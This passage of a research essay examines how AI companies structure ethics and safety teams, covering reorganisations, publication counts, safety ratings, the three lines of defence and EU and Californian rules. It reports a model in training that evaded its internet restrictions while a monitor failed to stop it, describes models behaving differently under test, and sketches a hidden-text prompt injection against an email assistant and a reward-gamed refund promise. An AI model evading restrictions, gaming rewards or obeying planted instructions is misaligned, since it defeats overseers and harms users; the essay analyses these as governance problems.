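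Researchers disagree about how much a procedure achieves by itself. Metcalf and colleagues warned that a checklist can make people think they have finished with ethics. They compared this danger to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures and gradually come to accept signs of a fault as normal. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed knew that a completed form changes nothing by itself, but that it can alert an expert who then talks to the team. This suggests judging a checklist by whether anyone reads the answers and can act on them.

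*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations and similarly distinguishes visible ethics from influential ethics. All four had public commitments and formal structures for responsible AI, but competition often weakened their effect. The ethics function's influence depended on how much authority it had and whether it could take a concern to someone more senior.

### Do safety staff face the same obstacles?

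Very few of these interviewees worked on alignment or the dangers of the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues included "safety" and "red teaming" among their search terms, but they mostly discuss findings about fairness, transparency, privacy and record-keeping.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems to find harmful behaviour, or do closely related work. They reported that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. They also applied the idea of decoupling to safety tests, which can become a formality if a company focuses on completing the procedure instead of finding dangers. But more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and several were university researchers. The study was about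 harm to users, so it offers little evidence about researchers who try to keep very capable systems under control.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included interviews with people at leading AI companies. One said that leaders there raised worries about AI improving itself and encouraged staff to think about them. But the interviews were about the future of AI research and did not examine whether safety teams could change a decision, and leaders who discuss a danger openly may still refuse to postpone a launch.

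Ethics and safety teams probably face some different obstacles. Staff who test models for weapons risks can point to a limit set in advance, while a fairness team often has no agreed threshold. Alignment researchers can often argue from product quality, because customers also want a model that follows instructions. But researchers studying how to control systems that don't exist yet may find it even harder than ethicists do to prove that their work prevented anything. Launch dates put pressure on all of these teams, as Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" at OpenAI suggests. To compare the teams' influence, researchers would need to interview ethics and safety staff at the same company about which decisions they had changed.

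## Did the work shrink after teams were broken up?

The leading AI companies kept publishing technical safety research after they reorganised their teams. They seem to have published less on ethics and bias, though the evidence is weaker. Nobody can confidently trace either trend to a particular reorganisation. Outsiders also have little way of counting work that never leads to a paper, such as reviewing a product or persuading its designers to change it.

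### What the numbers can hide

Staff numbers can mislead as a measure of whether the work shrank. Suppose a company had 10,000 employees in 2023, of whom 100 worked on responsible AI, and by 2026 it has 25,000 employees and 150 responsible-AI staff. It can truthfully announce that the group has grown by half, but the group's share of all staff has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. If the company now releases 60 products a year instead of 20, it also has half as many responsible-AI staff for each product. The share can mislead too if most of the new employees sell advertising, because they give the reviewers little extra work. Totals also depend on who is counted. Microsoft's published totals included people who did responsible-AI work only part of the time.

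The number of completed reviews is a poor measure of how thorough they were. A company that automates its reviews, as Meta has, can report more of them while people examine fewer products. A fall in the number might be an improvement if reviewers had stopped checking trivial changes and were spending longer on dangerous ones.

Outsiders can also list and check companies' promises. But Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that firms adopt responsible-AI principles partly to attract AI scientists, who tend to favour such principles. They collected the principles of more than 8,700 firms by hand and compared them with the firms' job advertisements, scientific papers and patents. Firms may sincerely believe in their principles, but the number of firms that have them partly reflects competition for scientists.

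A company can also improve its record of keeping promises by promising less. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares successive versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework. In the first version, the company wrote that it "would" pause development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second, it wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause, and in the third it dropped the commitment. In 2026 it told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework. Judged only on whether it kept its promises, Google would look more reliable than OpenAI, which promised its Superalignment team computing power in terms specific enough for people to notice that the team had not received it.

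### Company research on ethics

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. With a language model's help, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that included ethics, and sorted them into eight subjects. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received half a paper.

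Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), but the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues concluded that the companies were paying less attention to bias than before and that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

That claim is probably too strong. Anthropic published its study of discrimination in Claude's decisions in 2023, and the researchers' chart of paper counts omits any subject on which an institution had fewer than ten papers. A company could therefore publish an ethics paper every year without appearing in that part of the chart. Some ethics work may also now have a different label. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be corrected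 before release, and less as a pattern of errors that affects some groups more than others. A classifier might put a paper about a model's personality under alignment even if an ethicist wrote it.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and chatbots' influence on behaviour. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers, about 4% of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6%. Only six company papers and 16 university papers concerned behaviour, and none of these dealt with addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. The search terms for behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "loneliness", so they could have missed some relevant studies. The search also ended before OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and before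 the study of how Claude affects programmers' learning.

The figures are least useful for Meta, which split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's own website, and they counted only 64 Meta papers on generative AI, compared with 369 from Microsoft. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Meta's ethics research fell after the split.

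*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations, found that most AI firms had limited or no involvement in research on AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. Many of these firms probably never had an ethics team to break up, so reorganisation is unlikely to explain the general shortage of such research.

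Raw totals are harder to interpret because the whole field has grown. The NeurIPS conference accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a company that doubled its ethics papers there would have ended with a smaller share of the conference's papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures safety and ethics research as shares of each year's papers, using 69,344 papers from NeurIPS and nine other academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study includes universities as well as companies, so a change in its figures would not by itself show that companies had changed.

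### Company research on safety

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more closely at research meant to prevent large-scale accidents and misuse. The study found 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category. An earlier version left out some papers because of faulty code, which matters when the total is so small.

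In the corrected count, 31 papers were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpreting the computations inside them. None were about keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to favour some subjects. Training a model on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. This suggests that some safety research could survive the loss of a safety team because product managers want the results. Research with no product benefit depends more on someone protecting its budget.

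The subjects of the work also changed quickly. By 2026 OpenAI listed "safety oversight & control" among its safety projects and used an AI system to monitor its internal coding agents. A shift towards oversight and control is not evidence that the company had abandoned the older subjects.

The Future of Life Institute has a longer series. It extended the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of company publications that could help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI.

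| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, and the number of papers it published fell from 12 that year to nine in 2025. But it published five in the first five months of 2026, a pace that would give 12 for the full year. Some of the 2024 papers probably reported work the team did before it closed, since research often takes months to appear. Publishing did not collapse completely, but the numbers are too small to show whether OpenAI did less than it would have with the team intact. Paper counts are also a rough measure of work, because a single large project can take more staff and computing time than several short papers.

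### What independent ratings reveal about staffing

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic had the best overall score, a C+. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+.

The index contains very little information about the size of safety teams. Its survey included a question about roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers worked on each technical safety team, but the only figure in the published answers was "10+", from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or subjects without giving numbers. OpenAI listed Preparedness as one of its groups and Johannes Heidecke as the head of safety systems, but both details were out of date by the end of July.

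The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no stated power over releases. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI. These weaknesses limit what extra staff could achieve.

The institute relies mainly on company documents, research papers and news reports. It also surveys the companies, and five of the nine answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies rated in the previous edition took part in its survey. The institute cannot check most of what companies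 tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful. A company with good internal reviews that it keeps secret may therefore score worse than one that publishes an impressive procedure and rarely follows it.

The index is also better suited to studying safety teams than ethics teams. Its question about staff defines safety research as subjects such as interpretability, dangerous abilities and the control of AI systems, so a company could not list its specialists in discrimination there. The index does grade current harms, but mainly by how models perform in standard tests and by published incidents. One reviewer said this was not a fully representative assessment.

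### Where the staff went

Some departing staff continued their work elsewhere. In December 2021, a year after she left Google, Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI's effects independently of large technology companies. Alex Hanna, a member of her old team, joined as director of research. An early DAIR project used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African towns. Margaret Mitchell continued her ethics work at Hugging Face. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. These tests resemble the contest she had run at Twitter, though an outside group cannot withdraw a company's feature.

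Safety researchers have more often moved to competing laboratories. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI and continued working on supervising very capable models. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligent AI safely. Miles Brundage instead chose policy work and founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. OpenAI has also moved some work to its own nonprofit. It told the Future of Life Institute that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had become head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to support independent testing and safety research.

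Researchers can continue their work after such a move if the new employer has what they need. Leike needed large models and a lot of computing power, which Anthropic could provide. Gebru could study the social effects of AI without Google's models, and she no longer needed Google's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, so when one company's output falls, some of the work may have moved to another institution.

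Review work is much harder to take elsewhere. If a reviewer at Google leaves for a university, she can still write about the risks of image generators, but she can no longer read the plans for Google's next one or ask its developers to change the training data. Unless Google gives that duty to somebody else, the work stops. Strauss and colleagues describe a similar problem with data. Companies can see how people use their models and where the models fail, while outside researchers mostly depend on public incidents, limited records of conversations and their own tests.

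These examples are of well-known people, who can found institutes or choose between employers. Junior staff may have moved to unrelated jobs without anyone reporting it. To find out how much of the work moved elsewhere and how much stopped, researchers would have to follow every member of a team, including those who stayed at the company but no longer had time for ethics or safety.

### How much can reorganisation explain?

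Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The causes at DeepMind are difficult to separate. The researchers suggest that the company may have withheld research from competitors, and that it was changing from a research laboratory into the home of Gemini. The 2023 merger with Google Brain may have contributed to that change, but the merger affected far more than the ethics and safety teams. The researchers counted Google and DeepMind together, so the fall does not simply reflect papers being listed under a different employer after responsible-AI staff moved from one to the other in 2024.

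Twitter is the clearest case of lost capacity, because the one remaining member of its ethics team could hardly have continued the full programme of audits. Most members of Google's Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft's ethics and society team moved to other departments, so whether the work shrank there depended on how much of it they still did.

A useful test would compare the transferred reviewers with similar colleagues whom the company had not moved. Suppose the transferred reviewers spent 40% fewer hours on ethical reviews in the year after the move, while colleagues in an unchanged team spent 10% fewer. The reorganisation would then plausibly explain much of the difference, especially if both groups had the same number of products to review. Companies would have to release the records, and researchers would need to check that the two groups had been similar beforehand.

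Researchers have rarely been able to study responsible-AI work so directly. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two included controlled experiments and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Most of the others relied on what staff told researchers.

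## Is a separate team better than one built into research or products?

Staff inside a research or product group can correct a dangerous flaw early, while staff in a separate team are better placed to insist that a launch wait. Banks and many other large companies use both, an arrangement called the three lines of defence, though nobody has convincingly shown that it prevents harm. AI companies are largely free to choose, since neither the European Union nor California requires a company to keep a particular team. Google moved responsibility staff towards its model developers in 2024 and away from them in 2026.

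### The case for building safety in

Google in 2024 and OpenAI in 2026 moved staff closer to model development, where they can correct a model early. Suppose a company is training an assistant to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer closes a case. A safety researcher in the training group notices that the assistant is promising refunds the company won't pay. She can change the reward that afternoon. She also hears about other changes to the assistant before anyone documents them, so she has a better idea of what to test.

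Supporters of integration also worry that if a company has a separate safety team, other employees may stop looking for harms because they expect that team to catch them. OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it said that ethics did not belong to one owner or team.

But the researcher in the training group has the same boss as the people she may need to slow down. Changing a reward in the second week takes little work, so her manager will probably agree. A week before launch, the same request could make him miss his deadline, and she has no more authority than before. A shared duty is also hard to enforce. If forty engineers are all responsible for noticing that the assistant lies, and they all miss it, none of them has failed at a task assigned to them in particular. The company can assign the task to one of them, but then it is starting to create a specialist post.

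### The case for a separate team

Even honest people tend to judge a risk less strictly when they would lose by finding one. A manager who has promised to launch on Friday and sees an ambiguous test result on Wednesday will be inclined to believe the interpretation that lets him keep his promise. An assessor whose pay doesn't depend on the launch has less at stake in the same result, and her colleagues expect her to object sometimes.

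A separate team can also keep an overall view, which OpenAI may have lost when it divided its Preparedness work. For example, if one product group lets an assistant read calendars and another lets it answer strangers' messages, a reviewer who sees both plans might realise that a burglar could ask the assistant when a house will be empty.

Most importantly, a company can give a separate team the power to refuse. An embedded researcher could in theory have the same power, but she would have to use it against her own manager.

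Critics of separation reply that such a team knows only what the developers tell it. If the reviewers work from launch documents, they can miss dangers that the documents' writers never noticed. If they try to check everything themselves, they become slow, and product managers learn to describe their projects in ways that avoid a review. Separation also doesn't give a team authority. Google's Responsible Innovation team was separate from the product groups, but most of those groups did not have to consult it. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group.

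### A flaw found a week before launch

Imagine that a company plans to release an email assistant next Thursday. A tester discovers that a stranger can hide an instruction in a message, using white text on a white background, and make the assistant forward the user's password-reset emails to him. The trick works in 4% of attempts. The developers could fix the problem properly by retraining the model for a month, or add a filter by Thursday that would stop about half of the attacks. How the company responds depends partly on whether the tester works in a separate team or in one built into research or products.

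If the tester is embedded in the product group, she tells the product manager about the flaw within the hour. She helped build the feature, so she can explain the flaw clearly, and the engineers start on a filter that evening. The product manager or his vice president can delay the launch, but neither has to tell anyone else about the flaw. If they decide the filter is enough, the tester must accept their decision or appeal to someone above the people who write her performance reviews, so she takes most of the career risk. The manager takes some too, since thieves may empty a few hundred accounts after the launch, but by then he may have moved to another product.

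A tester in a central review team doesn't see the assistant until it is nearly finished, so the company is lucky that she finds the flaw a week before launch. She tells the head of review, who refuses to approve the assistant. If the company's rules make his approval compulsory, the launch stops unless a more senior executive overrules him and takes responsibility for the decision. If his approval is only advisory, the product manager can still launch on Thursday. The tester is fairly safe because her manager expects her to find problems, but the head of review is at greater risk. If a competitor releases a similar assistant the following week without visible trouble, product managers will say that he delayed the launch by a month for nothing.

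In a unit under public policy, the tester reports the flaw to the head of policy, and lawyers and press officers probably hear about it within a day. None of them can stop the launch, so the head of policy has to persuade the chief executive. He may do so quickly, since he can describe the likely headlines and regulator's letter better than most engineers could. But he may also worry about leaving a written record of the flaw and ask the tester to discuss it only by phone. She doesn't depend on the product manager for a promotion, but she takes a risk later if she wants to publish her result while her own department is telling legislators that such assistants are safe.

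A unit that reports to the board has the most protection, but it has to work through people who know little about the product. The tester tells the head of her unit, who calls the director in charge of the board's safety committee. The directors may take two days to arrange a meeting and then need an hour to understand what a hidden instruction is. If the company has given the committee power over releases, it can order a delay against the chief executive's wishes. Without that power, it can still ask him why he is launching, and he would probably rather postpone a product than quarrel with people who can dismiss him. He therefore bears more of the career risk than he would in the other arrangements. But if the developers feel that the tester reported them to the directors, they may stop telling her things, and she will find the next flaw later or not at all.

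A company can avoid part of this trade-off by setting rules for flaws that apply whichever team finds them. It could decide months in advance that no assistant may leak passwords in more than one attempt in a thousand. Anyone who found a worse result would have to report it to an executive outside the project, and the launch would need that executive's approval. The email assistant leaks passwords at 40 times that rate, or about 20 times with the filter, so the embedded tester could point to the limit and would know whom to tell. An ethics specialist whose objection has no agreed threshold would benefit more from talking to the designers early and from a mandatory review.

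### Three lines of defence

Risk managers have a standard way of combining embedded and separate staff. Schuett (2022) applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which he wrote while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

The first line is the people who make and sell a product, who are also responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who help them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of management and report to the board. In a bank, a loan officer might check whether a customer can repay, a risk department might limit how much the bank lends to builders, and an auditor might examine 50 old loans to see whether staff kept to the limit.

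At a laboratory such as OpenAI, Schuett would give first-line duties to the senior researchers who lead individual projects, and ultimate responsibility to the executives who run research and product development. He would also have a chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In the email example, the engineers would have to test for hidden instructions, and second-line staff would question the results. Auditors might check how often the company had released products that exceeded its limits. Embedded safety staff belong mostly to the first line and a central review team to the second. OpenAI's 2026 restructuring, which put safety and research under one vice president, makes the two lines harder to tell apart.

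The arrangement is common outside technology. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew of the arrangement said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. In 2022, he found no sign that the big technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted it, though the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors.

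There is much less evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk, and the better evidence concerns only internal audit. A survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The comparison is sensible because the units share an owner and a head office, but audited managers may want to believe that the audit helped. Other studies associate internal audit with preventing and detecting fraud. Among Denmark's 500 largest companies, those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely performed better financially, although successful companies can also more easily afford a risk department.

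Companies with three lines have still had scandals. Schuett treats this as weak evidence against the model, since the companies may have applied it badly. He also reports four weaknesses that Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto identified in 2015. First-line staff often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Second-line staff can be so close to the people making profits that they adopt the same attitude to risk, and they often lack the skill to challenge those people. The quality of an audit depends on the individual auditor. Second-line staff can therefore have both the closeness that critics commonly object to in integrated teams and the lack of skill they object to in separate ones. Other critics say three lines give a false sense of security because everyone assumes someone else is in charge, and that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line shows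 them.

Schuett concludes that the model's effect probably depends mostly on how a company implements it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for creating such a function, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to do it. The case for having both embedded staff and a separate team is fairly strong, because each can do something the other can't, but the evidence for any particular way of arranging them is weak.

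### David Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, thought the problem was more fundamental than structure. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he explained why he had resigned after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay.

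OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. After OpenAI strengthened its security, a model in training got round its restrictions on internet access, and a monitoring system alerted employees but failed to shut the model down. Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and believed there was a real risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, a company may not get a chance to correct its mistake.

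He therefore wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error couldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

The comparison suits the failed shutdown well. A plant that depended on one automatic switch would be badly designed, and a second, independent switch might have stopped the model. The comparison fits less well where engineers don't understand what they are protecting against. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor overheats and can estimate how likely two pumps are to fail together, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it. Two monitoring systems built from the same model might also miss the same trick. Robinson partly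 accepted this point, since he called for a new science of alignment before companies build much more capable models.

Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. People who must finish a safety report for every launch will naturally spend their time on the next launch, so a company that wants a broader view needs some safety staff who don't follow the launch schedule. Robinson doubted that rules were enough and thought much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies.

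OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that it was strengthening the security of its test environments and working more with outside evaluators. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had shelved a launch of its Astra model that week after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) added that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models. A company that has merged safety with research can therefore still refuse to launch. The case would be more useful for judging the merger if OpenAI disclosed whether safety staff could stop Astra themselves or had to convince an executive.

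Pusateri's published statement does not address the lack of colleagues from aviation or nuclear power. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, many commenters questioned Robinson's motives, and others defended him. On X, one reader wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. His finances might explain why he waited or why he could afford to resign, but they have no bearing on the claim that OpenAI employs no one who has run a reactor, which the company could easily disprove if it were false.

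Some evidence from beyond OpenAI supports his concern about culture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leaders' commitment and staff incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic got 50%, for promising regular training in information security. As with the AI Safety Index, these grades depend on what companies publish.

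### What the law requires

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice covers "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing those risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Commitment 8, the company must assign responsibility for overseeing how it handles risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and checking that the whole process is adequate.

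This is close to the three lines of defence with a board above them. The code presumes that a company has allocated these responsibilities properly if it follows a suggested model. A board committee or similar body oversees the work, and the executives who run research and products own the risks. At least one other executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors them, and an internal auditor or equivalent does the checking. The model therefore favours some separation. A vice president in charge of both research and safety, as at OpenAI, could not fill the monitoring role. However, OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, and the code allows other arrangements.

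Commitment 8 calls for adequate resources and a healthy risk culture. For example, companies should give staff who assess risks sufficient independence and not retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. The commitment protects functions and, to some extent, the people who perform them, so a company could close its safety team and still comply if it reassigned the work properly and updated its framework.

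Meta declined to sign the voluntary code, and companies that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought whistleblowers still lacked adequate legal protection. They recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel to the EU's AI Office, which opened one in November 2025.

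California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could still abolish a safety committee named in its framework, but it might have to explain publicly why.

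The act's whistleblower provisions protect individual employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in the same kind of job who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

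SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The password flaw that the tester found would probably not qualify, nor would an ethics researcher's discovery that a model discriminated against older loan applicants. The act also limits whom employees can report to. METR, the nonprofit evaluator at the centre of OpenAI's October dismissals, is not a public authority, so talking to it would not in itself have been a protected report. California's general whistleblower law might protect some of these employees, but mainly when they report that an employer has broken the law.

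SB 53's protection for individuals could sometimes make it harder to break up a team. Suppose five safety researchers report a catastrophic danger, and six months later the company splits up their team and gives them worse jobs. If they show that their report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If it can, the law does not stop it from splitting the team.

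## Did shared structures lead ethics and safety staff to cooperate, or was one absorbed?

Ethics and safety staff have worked together on several projects at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they began the best-documented ones before their companies put them in a shared unit. Most of the reorganisations since 2020 did not join the two groups. There is stronger evidence that executives in charge of products, research or public policy gained more control over ethics staff, safety staff or both.

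### What each outcome would look like

A shared structure could lead ethics and safety staff to cooperate, or safety could absorb ethics. Product, research or policy managers could also absorb both. Funding, leadership, research topics and authorship should differ depending on which happened.

| | Cooperation | Safety absorbs ethics | Management absorbs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Each group has money and computing time for its own questions | Ethics work depends on alignment managers and shrinks | Both groups depend on an executive with other priorities |
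| Leadership | Senior people come from both traditions | Safety specialists fill the senior posts | A product, research or policy executive decides |
| Topics | Both agendas continue, and some projects combine them | Questions about who suffers harm become items in safety tests | Topics survive if they help a product, a legal case or the company's reputation |
| Joint authorship | Both groups shape the questions in shared papers | Ethics staff contribute to safety papers, but rarely the reverse | Shared papers appear, but managers choose or edit them |

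Suppose a merged team is checking an assistant that advises people in debt. An alignment researcher wants to know whether it admits when it is unsure, and an ethicist wants to know whether people who write poor English get worse advice. If they cooperate, they might run one experiment that measures both. If the safety staff have absorbed the ethics staff, the team tests the assistant's honesty and leaves the language question for later. If managers have absorbed both groups, the team studies whichever problem the company's lawyers consider the bigger risk.

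More than one hypothesis can be true of the same company. For example, two researchers may design a study together and still need a policy executive's permission to publish it. Joint authorship is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because author lists usually give people's company but not their team, and a co-author may have written half the paper or only one paragraph.

### How often the two communities write together

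Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified each author as a safety or ethics researcher by the vocabulary of their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people from the same tradition. Among ties that included a safety researcher, 73.5% joined two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the two traditions counts once in the overall total but is included in both groups' totals.

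The share of co-author ties that stay within one tradition can be higher overall than for either group, because a tie between the groups counts once in the overall total but lowers both groups' figures. In a hypothetical set of ten ties, five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten ties, or 80%, stay within one tradition. But only five of the seven ties involving a safety researcher stay within safety (71%), and three of the five involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (60%).

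The published percentages imply that for every 100 ties between safety and ethics researchers, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, within a single field. The sums work only if every tie joins people labelled as either safety or ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe the people behind the 83.1% as exclusively focused on one subject, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in their network had used the vocabulary of both. If they left those authors out of the calculation, the figure measures only the separation between specialists, who make up about half the network.

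Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two communities depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results give this figure for authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 88.1% passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, which would happen even in a network with no divide.

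Their evidence of distance is also mixed. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller did not analyse authors by employer, and they left out technical reports and preprints, where companies publish much of their work. Their figures therefore describe the research community from which companies recruit. They cannot show whether two people at Google became more likely to write papers together after Google moved them into the same laboratory.

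### Problems that both sides study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, to see whether the two fields work on the same problems. Both fields study why AI systems give the answers they do, whether standard tests measure what they are supposed to, how developers obtain their data, and what governments should require. They also both study how a system can learn human values. For example, a safety researcher may train a model to follow people's preferences, while an ethicist asks whose preferences the developer collected.

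Although the subjects overlap, few of the papers discuss the other field in any depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 were classified as "critical bridging", and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

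The largest category, "disengagement", is probably less hostile than its name suggests. An author who proves a theorem about fair lending may have no reason to mention loss of control. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, agreement was only moderate at first, and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. So the exact number of bridging papers matters less than how rare they are.

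Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, which combines joint work with open disagreement, and suggest studying how one group's safeguards affect the harms that concern the other. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, cites studies in which filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English. A safety engineer can reduce a chatbot's insults without noticing that it now rejects some people's ordinary speech. An ethics researcher on the same team could check for this before launch.

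However, none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The two fields overlap mostly on values and governance, and much less on engineering, so a company that wanted its ethics and safety staff to cooperate on its models would have few published examples to follow.

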